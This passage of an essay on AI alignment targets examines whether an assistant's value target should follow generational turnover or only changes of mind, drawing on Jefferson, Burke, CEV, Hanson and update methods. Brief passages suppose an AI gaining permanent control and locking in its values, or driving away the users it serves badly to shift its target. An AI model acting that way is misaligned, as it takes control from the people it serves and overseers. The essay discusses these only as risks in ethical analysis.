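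A fair developer would also apply the condition to the people leaving the population. If the older generation learnt its opposition to the practice under a regime that punished doubt, turnover has replaced less freely formed values with freer ones. Examining only the newcomers' upbringing would favour the older values merely because they came first. People raised by indoctrination would still belong to the reference population even if their values didn't meet the condition, and whether the AI should follow even a genuine change in their values is a separate question.

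### Growing up with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can shape people's first values, as a school does, but developers may later use those values to train its successor. In the example of the 1,000 people, the developer could have trained an assistant when 54% of them opposed the practice, so that its answers favour opposition. The 300 newcomers grow up using it. Half of them adopt its view, and the other half support the practice at the same 70% rate as before. Only 105 newcomers now support it, instead of 210, and average support ends at 47.5% instead of 58%. The developer surveys the population again, finds that most people still oppose the practice, and trains the next assistant accordingly.

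The assistant has prevented a new majority without changing anybody's mind. Adoption of its view by more than about 38% of the newcomers would have been enough. A developer looking at the survey would see stable values and might take them as confirmation that the target was right.

A developer can't easily tell what the newcomers would have valued without the assistant. The developer can at least compare an adult's values before and after they use it, but a child has no earlier values to compare, and a childhood without the assistant would have had other influences, none of them neutral. The developer could compare children who used the assistant heavily with similar children who hardly used it, but once nearly everyone uses one, there may be few children left in the second group.

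Parents influence their children far more than an AI assistant does, so influence alone can't be the objection. But parents disagree with one another, so children meet other views outside the home, whereas a single assistant could give millions of households the same answer. Ammann also worries that AI systems that optimise for values people have already made explicit will narrow what people notice, making it harder for them to discover new values. That would be a particular problem for someone still finding out what there is to value.

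Under the weaker condition, an assistant could be an acceptable influence even if many children ended up agreeing with it. It would need to give reasons, present opposing views fairly and encourage children to look for more, as a good school would. A developer could check some of this by examining the assistant's conversations, without waiting fifteen years to see what its users believe.

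## The case for following the population as it now stands

In the 1,000-person example, turnover alone raised support for a practice from 46% to 58%. A developer that trained its assistant when most members opposed the practice now has to decide whether to retrain it. Calling the rise a genuine change doesn't settle this, because there may be good reasons for an AI to ignore one. The developer may have promised to align the assistant with what people want, but that promise is ambiguous.

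### Fixed and moving targets

A reader who asks a bookshop to reserve the best-selling novel for December may mean the book that leads the list today, or whichever book leads it in December. Similarly, "what people want" may mean the particular things people want when the developer trains the system, or whatever they want when the system acts. "People" may also mean either those who belonged to the population at the start or those who belong to it now.

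The table uses the version of the example in which people also change their minds. It assumes they do so before any turnover and that the dead keep their last views.

| What the target represents | At the start | After people change their minds | After the turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original members' original views | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| The original members' latest views | 46% | 54% | 54% |
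| The current members' current views | 46% | 54% | 64.5% |

The figures are identical on the day of training, so testing the assistant's answers at launch couldn't show which target the developer intended. Someone who thinks an AI should follow conversion but not turnover is in effect defending the original members' latest views as the target.

The risk of manipulation doesn't clearly favour either a fixed or a moving target. A system with a moving target could gain by making people's wants easier to satisfy, or by changing who belongs to the population. A system with a fixed target could gain by keeping people's views as they were, since people who still agree with it are more likely to cooperate.

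### The claims of the living

The simplest argument for following turnover is that newcomers have the same standing as the people they replaced. Each of the original 1,000 counted equally in the first average, and arriving later doesn't make anybody matter less. If the developer kept the figure at 46%, it would count 300 people who have died and ignore 300 who are alive.

Counting the dead wouldn't be enough to keep the old majority. If all 1,300 people who have ever belonged counted equally, 670 of them, or about 52%, would support the practice. For opponents to still outnumber supporters, the developer has to count the dead and also leave out the newcomers.

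In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He began from the premise that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but must not deplete it for those who follow. He argued that a person's right to land ends at death, and that whoever takes the land next does so under the laws of the surviving society. Jefferson held that a society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so a whole generation cannot bind its successors either.

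Jefferson imagined a generation whose members all reach 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later, to work out how long a decision could last. They could take on a 34-year debt at 21, but only a one-year debt at 54. Real generations overlap, so he set the limit for a decision at the point when most of the adults alive when it was made have died. Using a table of 23,994 deaths by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that half the adults living at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution expires after that time, and that enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

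The figure depends on how long people live. If adults were spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78 and all died at 78, half of them would have died after 30 years.

Jefferson's limit is a maximum, so it doesn't determine how often to update the target. In the example, 700 of the original 1,000 people are still alive, and the old target would still be valid under his rule even though the majority has changed. The living could repeal it sooner, but Jefferson thought the power to repeal was a poor substitute for an expiry date, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery interfere. An AI system raises a similar problem, because it keeps acting on old judgments until somebody pays to replace them. With an expiry date, the developer would have to ask people again.

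The argument is much weaker for people who merely stop using a product. Voters on Chatbot Arena come and go so quickly that, under Jefferson's rule, a target based on them would expire within weeks. But most people who stop voting on a website are still alive, and AI systems may still affect them. Whether they keep their claim depends on whether the reference population is the site's voters or everyone the systems affect.

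### Madison's and Burke's objections

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, written in February 1790, Madison replied that the living inherit benefits as well as laws. He argued that people who enjoy improvements made by the dead owe something in return, and that a debt may have paid for something that helps later generations, such as repelling an invasion. His condition was that the living shouldn't owe more than they had received.

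This is a good reason to keep promises and repay loans, but a weak reason to preserve opinions. Suppose the 300 people who died had paid for a hospital on condition that it treat patients for free. The current members would have a reason to keep treatment free, but the donation wouldn't give them a reason to oppose an unrelated practice.

Madison also feared that a government the people revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk a period with no government. He thought that if property laws lapsed, people would fight over what should replace them, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. These worries mostly concern laws that lapse all at once, whereas a developer can keep the old target in force until it has collected new judgments. Generational replacement is also slow. A user base can change much faster, but a developer could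 phase in changes or wait for a second survey without permanently discounting anybody's views.

Madison's argument about consent is harder to answer. He held that a majority may bind a minority only because everyone has agreed to majority rule. If people who come of age couldn't agree tacitly, a society would have to pass every law again unanimously whenever somebody joined, or get each newcomer's express agreement to majority rule. Madison therefore inferred that people assent unless they explicitly dissent. A developer might likewise say that newcomers who use its assistant without complaint have accepted the assistant's values.

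But a developer can infer less from silence than a government can. A citizen who objects to a law can vote for its repeal, while a user who objects to an assistant can often do little except leave, and then their preferences disappear from the data. People who are affected by the assistant but never use it can't even leave. Besides, Madison's newcomers accept majority rule in a society where they will be part of future majorities. Their acceptance doesn't justify a rule under which the developer never counts them. Madison himself hoped the country would keep Jefferson's principle in view as "a salutary curb on the living generation" when it was tempted to burden its successors.

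In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke objected to the idea that the living may remake their society as they please. He called them "temporary possessors and life-renters" who owe something to both their ancestors and their descendants. If they changed the state with every fashion, no generation would be linked to the next, and people would be "little better than the flies of a summer". Parents wouldn't know what to teach their children, because the standards would have changed by the time the children grew up. Burke described the state as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, since its aims take many generations to achieve.

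In *Rights of Man*, Paine answered that every generation must be as free to act for itself as those before it, and condemned "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave". Burke's own partnership also gives newcomers a claim, because they were the unborn partners of the generation that has just died. And Burke allowed for change, since he compared the state to "a permanent body composed of transitory parts" and thought that inheriting institutions left people free to improve them.

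Burke also denied that the will of the people is the standard of right and wrong. That is a reason not to build a target from average opinion at all, and it would apply equally if 120 opponents of the practice had changed their minds. Madison's worry about instability also applies when people change their minds. Both are reasons to change a target slowly, but neither is a reason to update it when existing members of the population change their minds and not when new members join.

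### An AI aligned in 1956

Value lock-in occurs when institutions or AI systems keep the values of one time in force and make them hard to revise. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, illustrates it with the Dartmouth Summer Research Project, a 1956 workshop on artificial intelligence. Suppose its members had succeeded in creating AI that summer, aligned it with their own values, and deployed it as widely as language models are today. People in the twenty-first century would find the AI's values repressive, and continuing to use it would entrench the moral consensus of 1956 and constrain how they live. Freedman adds that developers may put off realignment because collecting preferences and retraining are expensive, and proposes a cheaper way to update.

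Updating that system only when people change their minds would still leave it largely tied to the values of 1956. Nearly everyone who was an adult then has since died, so the developer would be consulting a few people in their late eighties or older. Once they died, the target could never change again.

The developer could instead ignore the views people hold when they join the population and add up each year's changes of mind among the people then in it. This method would never run out of people to track, but by Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimates it would have missed more than a third of the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations. By the same estimates, the total would have moved in the wrong direction until 1991.

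A target updated only when people change their minds can drift even when society doesn't change. Suppose adults are spread evenly between 18 and 78. In every generation, 65% support some policy at 18, and support falls by half a percentage point a year to 35% at 78. Average support is always 50%, because new adults make up for the decline among older ones. But the target would fall by half a point every year, reaching 40% after 20 years and zero after a century, when even the oldest adults would still be at 35%.

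A fair objection is that the 1956 example persuades people today because they prefer today's values. A society could instead establish equal rights, train its AI on those values, and then raise a generation that rejects them. An AI that tracked the current population's values would follow that decline, while one that kept the original values might resist it.

One can argue for following turnover without assuming that values improve. If developers never change the target, a mistake in it stays in force even after everyone alive has recognised it. Following turnover lets a generation introduce new mistakes, but its successors can correct them, provided they still have the freedom to do so. A generation bent on taking away other people's rights may not leave them that freedom. Some people would rather use idealised values, the values people would hold if they were better informed and had reflected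 more, in the hope of avoiding both dangers.

### How an assistant can hold its users back

Three researchers at Google DeepMind have modelled lock-in mathematically. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each simulated user a personal assistant. The user's values are V, the assistant's record of them is M, and the values that would suit current conditions best are E. At each step,

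$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w_{\text{learn}}(E_t - V_t) + w_{\text{soc}}(\bar V_t - V_t) + \text{noise}$$

In the first equation, the assistant's record moves towards the user's current values at rate λ. In the second, the user learns from conditions, and their values drift towards the average of their social contacts' values (V̄) and change a little at random. The assistant also pulls the user's values back towards its record of them, with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how much the assistant influences the user.

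Suppose conditions change at a constant speed. For a single user, the model implies a lag of

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda\, w_{\text{learn}}} \text{ steps}$$

At the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w_learn = 0.05), the user lags 40 steps behind current conditions, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. If α stays at 0.1 and the assistant learns five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

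Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in conditions. Users under weak influence adapted quickly, while those under strong influence got stuck with outdated values. They kept using their assistants anyway, because people in this model judge an assistant by how well it matches them, and the assistants' values were outdated too. The delay ends if conditions then stay the same, because the assistant eventually catches up with the user and stops pulling them back.

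The delay can also spread to the rest of society. In another version of the model, institutions respond to what people value, so they change more slowly when users' values do. If institutions respond to opinion at the same rate as people learn from conditions, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressure when assistants have no influence, and at a third of that speed with the default influence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence and update its record faster when conditions have moved far from the user's values.

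Nobody enters or leaves the model's population, so according to Tomašev and colleagues, the model leaves out generational replacement and is reasonable only over periods shorter than a generation. It shows how an assistant could slow conversion, but it doesn't test a target that ignores turnover.

Adding newcomers could change the result in either direction. If each newcomer gets a personal assistant with no record of them, the assistant has no old values to pull them back towards, and turnover would help society adapt. But suppose one assistant with a fixed target serves everybody, so that λ is zero and M never changes. At the default strengths, if conditions changed once and then stayed constant, users would settle only a third of the way from the old target to the values that suit the new conditions. Every later generation would settle at the same point, so the shortfall would be permanent.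 Tomašev and colleagues find a similar lasting pull when they add values written by developers to the model.

The finding that any fixed amount of influence is harmful under steady change follows partly from the model's assumptions that the assistant can pull users only towards its record of them and that adapting to conditions is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant tied to older values might then protect people.

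### Who could decide which newcomers count

A developer who wanted to follow good newcomers and ignore bad ones would need somebody to tell them apart. Jefferson pointed out that when one person dies, the laws of the surviving society can decide who gets the land, but when one generation replaces another, there is "no umpire but the law of nature", because nobody has authority over both generations to judge between them.

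An AI company is poorly placed to decide which newcomers count, because it has its own views and customers to please. The existing members also have a stake in the decision. In the example of the launch in a new country, the home country's users would have voted to exclude the newcomers just to keep their own answer winning. And if newcomers had to share the existing values before they counted, turnover could never correct a mistake in those values.

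This argument may seem to prove too much, since a developer has to decide who counts anyway. Counting "everyone here now" leaves that decision to whoever controls entry to the population, such as an immigration ministry or the company's marketing department. Freedman found that a system's output can change substantially depending on whose preferences it combines, and left principled ways of choosing those people to future work.

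Setting a rule for membership is different from judging each person who arrives. A rule such as "every adult resident" doesn't depend on people's opinions, and a developer can adopt it before knowing whom it will help. The rule isn't entirely neutral, since counting residents instead of citizens favours some people over others, but it does prevent the developer from excluding newcomers because they disagree.

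### Losing a majority without losing the argument

Of the 700 original members still alive, 330 oppose the practice. They used to belong to a majority of 540 and are now in a minority, although nobody has persuaded them of anything. They might reasonably feel that they have lost control of their own society.

The deaths alone were enough to end the old majority, so the newcomers aren't solely responsible for this. The remaining opponents could regain that majority only if the dead kept their votes. These opponents still have their own votes and can try to persuade the newcomers. When they were young, they too replaced people whom nobody had persuaded.

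Existing members of the population have a stronger complaint when the change is sudden. Generational replacement gives people years to argue with those who are growing up, but a product launch can bring in enough new users to reverse an assistant's advice before existing users have met any of them. Phasing in the change would give existing users some time to argue without giving them a permanent veto.

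People can also change a population's membership deliberately. A company could recruit users who agree with it, a government could expel its opponents, and an AI system could drive away the people it serves badly. Fixing the target wouldn't remove the incentive to do this, because whoever controlled the membership at that moment would shape the target permanently. Developers would do better to use membership rules that neither they nor the system controls, and to keep counting people who have been pushed out. Former users and exiles are still alive, so a developer can ask them what they want.

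Murder, which Baum lists among the ways to bias an AI, is the hard case. A developer that counted only the survivors would reward the killers, so it should probably keep counting the victims' last known views, even though that gives some of the dead a vote. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 300 people in the example who died of old age.

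## The case against treating replacement as a reason to change the target

Even if newcomers deserve the same weight as the people they replace, their arrival may be a poor reason for an AI to change its behavior. In the 1,000-person example, support for the practice rose from 46% to 58% although nobody learned anything new about it. A critic can fairly ask why an AI that was right to oppose the practice before the turnover should support it afterward.

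### Births, deaths and departures

Suppose that half of 100 couples oppose some practice and the other half support it. The opponents have three children each and the supporters have one. If four in five children adopt their parents' view and the rest adopt the opposite one, 65% of the next generation will oppose the practice. The increase from 50% is due entirely to the difference in family size.

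In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, Vogl and Freese (2020) measured how differences in family size shift average opinion. Using interviews with 12,017 American adults from 2004 to 2018, they found that people with many siblings were more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage. Because larger families supply more adults to the next generation, they recalculated the averages with each person weighted by one over the number of children in their childhood home. This lowered opposition to abortion from 57% to 53% and opposition to same-sex marriage from 41% to 38%. Larger families tended to be more religious and less educated, which accounted for most of the link between family size and these views.

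Migration can have a similar effect. About a quarter of Scandinavia's population emigrated between 1850 and 1920. Knudsen (2019), in *Those Who Stayed*, treated unusual first names as a sign that a household cared less about fitting in, and found that children from such households were more likely to leave. The districts that lost more individualists this way became more collectivist, and Knudsen still finds a difference in recent surveys, though the long-run evidence is mostly descriptive. These districts changed because their more individualist residents had sailed to America, not because those who stayed had been argued out of individualism. *Does Emigration foster Conservatism?* warns that a country today may look stubbornly traditional because its liberals have left, but adds that the Baltic states lost many people while growing richer and more democratic.

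When injustice raises one group's death rate, the population's average values shift away from that group's. *Black Lives Matter*, a study of the American electorate, estimated that excess deaths among Black Americans from 1970 to 2004 reduced the Black voting-age population in 2004 by 1.7 million. Without these deaths, John Kerry would have received about 900,000 more votes in that year's presidential election and George W. Bush about 100,000 more. The deaths could also have changed the winners of seven Senate races and eleven races for governor. A developer who aligned an AI with the average American adult of 2004 would have built this inequality into the target.

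So turnover changes the average view for causes unrelated to the reasons for or against it. But keeping the old target doesn't avoid this problem, because earlier births, deaths and departures produced the old average too, and its origins give the 46% no advantage over the 58%. Where the deaths were unjust, a developer could give more weight to the group that lost members. That would be hard to do consistently, since death rates also differ by income and region, but it would address the injustice more directly than preserving the views of an earlier population that had lost people in the same way.

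Replacement can change a population's values without anyone being persuaded by reasons. This matters most to a developer who consults people only for evidence about which values are better. It matters much less if people have a right to a say. An election, for example, is still valid if one party won because its voters came from larger families.

### A society in which nobody ages

A society that cured ageing would lose most of its population turnover, but its members could still change their minds. In 2020, people on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether such a society would lose anything of value. Barnett (2020), in *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future*, listed slower change in entrenched values among the likely effects of a cure. A commenter, Michael St Jules, objected that a lot of moral progress happens because people with wrong views die.

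Barnett replied that letting everyone now alive die and putting later generations in control "is not a reliable idealization process", meaning that it can't be relied on to produce people's idealised values. Barnett pointed out that the people who praise generational change are mostly young and disagree with their elders, but will one day be old and disagree with the young. People from earlier centuries would hate many of today's values, so people today should expect to dislike many later ones. People who notice that history has been moving towards their own views can easily assume it will continue to do so, a mistake Barnett suspected the communists of the early twentieth century made.

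Barnett also argued that values can get worse in many more ways than they can get better. St Jules accepted this but thought each way of getting worse was much less likely, provided reason has some influence on what people come to believe. St Jules added that young people can examine inherited views with less attachment to them.

That last point is the best argument that turnover can improve values. People who grow up under new conditions have experiences that their elders lacked at the same age, and fewer old commitments to defend. But they also lack some of their elders' knowledge, as when a generation born after a war knows less about war than its parents do. St Jules agreed that older people may have better views at a given time because they are better informed. A new cohort's opinion therefore deserves more weight on some questions than on others, and it isn't an improvement just because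 it is new.

It also matters why older people find it hard to change. Another commenter, Will Bradshaw, had studied how the immune system ages, and thought nobody knew how much of the loss of mental flexibility comes from ageing rather than from having already learned a great deal. If ageing is to blame, a cure would let people go on revising their views, and society would depend less on newcomers. If learning is to blame, people could be healthy at 200 and still be set in their ways. Even then, society might find another remedy. The Roots of Progress, a blog, considers the "old guard" a real problem and suggests that influential positions might have a mandatory retirement age of 350, so that old people would give up power while still alive.

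Barnett's objection that turnover doesn't track reasons also applies to conversion, in which individuals change their minds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a book, a documentary, falling in love or even indigestion might slightly alter someone's values without any reasoning. A developer who ignored turnover on these grounds would also have to examine the reasons behind every change of mind. The objection is a good argument against treating any shift in average values as an improvement, but it doesn't justify following conversion while ignoring turnover.

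### Hanson's comparison between AIs and descendants

Another objection is that the argument for changing the target after turnover proves too much. If later people's values should guide an AI simply because those people replaced earlier ones, then the values of AIs that replaced people would seem to have the same claim to guide it.

The economist Robin Hanson makes the comparison to defend AIs, arguing in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that future AIs will literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and holds that most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He argues that people are now training AIs to value love, art, law and democracy, and that those AIs will tend to pass these values on to the AIs they build. He thinks fighting them for being strange would be a "huge evolutionary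 mistake".

In an essay on Hanson's criticism of people who worry about AI, Carlsmith sets out the wider argument roughly as follows:

1. People fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they expect AIs to be more violent and to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless.
2. Neither expectation is right. AIs will have to fit into human jobs and obey human laws, so they will be more like us than people fear. Future humans will be less like us, because human values have always changed a great deal, mostly through competition, technology and chance rather than reflection.
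3. The extra fear of AIs is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards our own group.

Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs needs more argument. An AI can do a human job without having human values, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the real power. The claim about future humans is more interesting, but Hanson's conclusion doesn't follow from it. If human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards, people who care about the future have a reason to steer human values as well, not a reason to worry less about AIs.

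Hanson replies by asking whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after thinking it over. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

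Likewise, the fact that 58% of the 1,000 people now approve of the new majority view isn't evidence that the change was good. It would be more informative to know whether the opponents who died would have come to accept that view, given the newcomers' experience and time to think.

Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later people value. Steering which people come to exist can be an attempt to take too much control of the future, even though it isn't the same as brainwashing someone who already exists.

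### Must people who accept later generations also accept AIs?

Whether someone who accepts later generations' values must also accept AIs' values depends on why they accept the later generations'. If their only reason is that values always drift anyway, they have no obvious place to stop, since AIs' values would be one more drift. But the case for counting newcomers relied on a different reason, which was that they are living members of the population and the AI's decisions affect their lives.

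Descent plays no part in that case, since an immigrant who descends from no one in the population counts just as much as somebody's grandchild. So even if Hanson is right that AIs are our descendants, they would get a say only if they had interests of their own that a decision could harm. If some AIs have such interests, people who accept human newcomers should take those AIs' claims seriously. Carlsmith notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AI, is generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel.

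Having different values isn't a good enough reason to exclude AIs either. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, meaning that a powerful AI with even slightly wrong goals could produce a worthless future. An AI that cared about everything people care about except avoiding boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. But Carlsmith has friends who would be content with that, and asks whether they are as dangerous as the AI. If every small difference counts, the argument also rules out other people, and eventually one's own future self, whose values may have changed slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and thinks many humans would do far better with the future than an AI with alien goals. Still, anyone who excludes AIs only because their values differ needs to explain why differences between humans are tolerable.

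Two other differences are more promising. One is whether someone has chosen the newcomers' opinions for them. Carlsmith says people need to explain why a toy programmed to say "Biden" shouldn't get a vote. An assistant is a harder case than the toy, but the problem is similar if its developer has trained it to give a particular answer. If the developer in the example trained its assistant to oppose the practice, ran 1,000 copies, and counted each copy as a member, opposition would rise from 42% of 1,000 people to 71% of 2,000 members. Most of that opposition would come from the developer's own training decision. Indoctrinated children raise a milder form of this problem, but they have interests regardless of what anyone has taught them, and nobody can quickly create a thousand of them.

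An AI also differs from a new human generation in how long it could hold power. Human generations overlap, so the young depend on the old for years, share power with them for decades, and then lose it to their own successors. No generation has complete control permanently. An AI that gained such control might never give it up, which would lock in its values for good.

Both differences could disappear. If AIs had interests of their own and opinions that no developer had chosen, and they shared power under rules that others could enforce, it would be hard to accept humans replacing other humans while refusing these AIs any say. That would be an argument for admitting them to the population on fair terms, but not for letting them replace everyone else.

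### What people would want on reflection

Some proposed targets aren't meant to follow anyone's current opinions. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as a goal for a superintelligent AI. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would consider what he would choose if he knew that. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity, on moral as well as factual questions. The AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

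For such a target, a survey of today's opinions is only a starting point. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains why the AI shouldn't just predict what people will think in a thousand years and do that. The AI would itself influence what they came to think, and without its influence people might have damaged their own minds while trying to improve them. Not every change is an improvement. Changes count as progress if they would come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better, a list that does not include people dying and being born.

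Turnover can still get in at the start, because CEV extrapolates the people who exist when the AI runs it. That includes small children, so newcomers join at birth. Whether their arrival changes the result depends on how far reflection brings people together. The earlier two-group formula, shift in shares times gap in support, gives a rough idea:

| Gap between old and young | Shift in shares | Effect of turnover |
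|---|---|---|
| 40 points, as surveyed | 0.30 | 12 points |
| 10 points, if reflection narrows it | 0.30 | 3 points |
| 0 points, if reflection removes it | 0.30 | none |
| 60 points, if reflection widens it | 0.30 | 18 points |

If the old oppose the practice only because they wrongly believe it makes people ill, better information could close the gap, and it wouldn't matter who was alive at the time. But some gaps may remain even with better information. St Jules expected that even idealised versions of people from different generations would disagree, because their upbringing and experience would lead them to weigh the same reasons differently. Carlsmith calls the assumption that most humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on how moral views that agree about giving to charity can lead to wildly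 different conclusions when people push them to extremes.

The table is only a guide, because CEV isn't an average. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If that 10% died out, the result could change even if the majority stayed the same.

Yudkowsky's reasons for proposing CEV suggest that the target should not change when the population is replaced. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence. If they had given it their own values, it would have promoted glorious death in battle. CEV is meant to be a target they could have chosen without ruining the future for everyone after them. A target that came out very differently for the Greeks and for us would fail at this. It would also be unclear why the generation alive at launch should decide for all the others.

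Arbital's reasons for starting with the living are mostly about fairness and keeping the peace. "Everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people can agree on, it covers everyone in the current political process, and the dead can't object to being left out. The living could also decide on reflection to include the dead. None of these reasons implies that the living have better values. A commenter on the article doubts that the boundary is so obvious, and imagines one person who wants equal weight for everyone who has ever lived and another who wants to count the people who would have been born later. Under either rule, turnover would have less effect on who counts.

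CEV has a gap because it extrapolates the growth of existing people, whereas a good part of past value change came from new people growing up under new conditions. If people can reach some insights only by starting without the old commitments, extrapolating today's adults might miss those insights, though including today's children helps a little.

None of this gives a present-day developer much reason to ignore newcomers. Nobody knows how to compute CEV, and Arbital describes it as too difficult a goal for a first attempt at advanced AI. Yudkowsky also warns against people using this sort of reasoning on each other. He says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept his answer, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. An AI company that told the 580 supporters they would oppose the practice if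 they thought harder would be doing much the same thing as the politician.

### Opinions as evidence of moral truth

A superintelligent AI might instead try to work out what is morally right and do that. A wiki article, also titled *Coherent extrapolated volition*, describes this alternative and a combined version, in which the AI follows CEV unless doing so would be morally impermissible. If there are moral truths, people's opinions are at most evidence about them, so population turnover would not by itself change the target the way it can change the result of a vote.

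Deaths shouldn't matter, just as a witness's statement doesn't lose its value when the witness dies. The relevant figure is therefore the 52% support among all 1,300 people who have ever belonged to the population. Newcomers account for the entire rise from 46%.

How much evidence the newcomers' opinions add depends on how they formed them. If 300 people each thought about the practice in the light of their own experience, their opinions are 300 new pieces of evidence, but if they all repeat what one teacher told them, the total is closer to one. Likewise, six siblings who take their view of abortion from their parents add hardly any evidence beyond their parents' opinions. Vogl and Freese's reweighting, which gives every family the same total weight, would be a reasonable first correction for someone using opinions as evidence. Applying it to an electorate would be strange, because each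 sibling is entitled to a vote.

### Would you follow the shift if it went the other way?

In the forum debate, St Jules admitted to having a personal reason not to cure ageing soon. Younger generations were closer to St Jules's own views, so turnover would make those views more common. Few people who defend or attack turnover are so open, but many must have a similar preference. One way to check is to reverse the example. Suppose 70% of the old and 30% of the young support the practice. The same deaths and arrivals now reduce support from 54% to 42%. Someone who wanted the AI to follow the rise to 58% should also want it to follow this fall, or explain how the cases differ.

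American views on same-sex marriage are a real version of the test because turnover pushes them in both directions at once. Younger cohorts are more supportive than the ones they replace, while large families add to the opposition. Vogl and Freese estimate that differences in family size raised the number of American adults opposed to same-sex marriage in 2018 from 46.9 million to 54.8 million, even though overall opposition had fallen from 58% to 25% since 2004. A liberal who welcomes the young cohorts but wants to correct for large families fails the test, as does a conservative who welcomes the large families but dismisses young people's views as a fashion. Similar conflicts arise outside America. PsyPost's *Demographic differences in fertility linked to generational shifts in the political landscape* reports that people with more conservative attitudes have more children and grandchildren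 in most of the European countries studied.

A developer can justify some exceptions if it applies them whichever side gains. It might refuse to follow any shift that would take away other people's vote. It might also correct for newcomers whom a government had indoctrinated, even when the indoctrination favoured the developer's own opinions. Anyone who says the direction matters because one side is right about marriage holds a respectable position, but their target is then moral truth, and they should stop citing public opinion when it agrees with them.

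A rule can pass the test and still be wrong, since a person can be consistently wrong. The test is also a problem for people who say an AI should follow conversion but not turnover. The recent fall in American support for same-sex marriage probably came from adults changing their minds, so they have to be willing for the AI to follow that fall too.

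## How update methods treat turnover

After deciding whether to follow turnover, a developer still needs an updating method that implements the decision. The most developed proposal, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, follows both turnover and conversion and has no way to distinguish them.

### A jury that keeps recruiting

Standard RLHF gives each answer a single score. Freedman's method gives it a separate score for each rater, and works in three stages:

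1. **Learning shared components.** The developer collects many comparisons, labelled by who made them, and uses them to train a small number K of scoring functions. A rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of these components, so two people with different values share the same components but have different weights.
2. **Voting.** The AI system drafts several candidate answers. A jury of these individual reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
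3. **Recruiting new jurors.** Later, a new group of people answers a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the components fixed and fits only K weights for each newcomer. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

Fixed components make updating easy, but they could be a problem after a lot of turnover. If newcomers care about something that the original raters never disagreed about, there may be no component for it, and then no choice of weights can represent their view.

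To keep the jury current, Freedman proposes a sliding window. In each period the developer recruits the same number of new jurors and drops those who joined ω or more periods ago. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, then

$$\text{distance}(\text{jury},\ \text{population now}) \;\le\; \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

The distance is the average amount by which people's weights would have to move to turn one group into the other, ignoring how strongly each person feels overall. Estimation error comes from fitting jurors' weights imperfectly, and sampling error comes from using a limited number of jurors. The last term, staleness, arises because some jurors joined when the population was different. With a window of 5 periods, the jurors joined between zero and four periods ago, or two on average. If the population moves by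 at most 0.04 per period, the staleness term is 4 × 0.04 / 2 = 0.08.

The example of the 1,000 people illustrates the bound. If supporters of the practice are scored +1 and opponents −1, a drift of 0.04 means that support changes by two percentage points a period, and a staleness of 0.08 means that the jury is four points behind the population. If support climbs steadily from 46% to 58% over six periods, the jurors in the final window come from populations with 50%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 58% support, so about 54% of them support the practice. The jury reaches a majority in favour two periods after the population does. A shorter window would reduce this delay but increase the sampling error, because it would contain fewer jurors.

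### Two histories with the same jury

Freedman describes this model as "intentionally agnostic" about whether values shift because people come and go or because individuals change. The climb from 46% to 58% could have happened in either way:

- **Turnover.** In each period, 50 older members die and 50 younger people join. The population loses 15 supporters and gains 35.
- **Conversion.** The same 1,000 people stay throughout, and 20 opponents change their minds in each period.

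Support rises by two points a period in both histories, so in any given period the developer recruits jurors from the same mix of opinions under either history and can expect the same answers. It can't tell afterwards which history occurred, because every juror is new and answers only once.

The difference would matter if the developer tried to update the jury by questioning the old jurors again. In the conversion history this would work, because the jurors have changed along with everyone else. In the turnover history, the surviving jurors would repeat their old answers, and the newest members of the population would still be missing from the jury.

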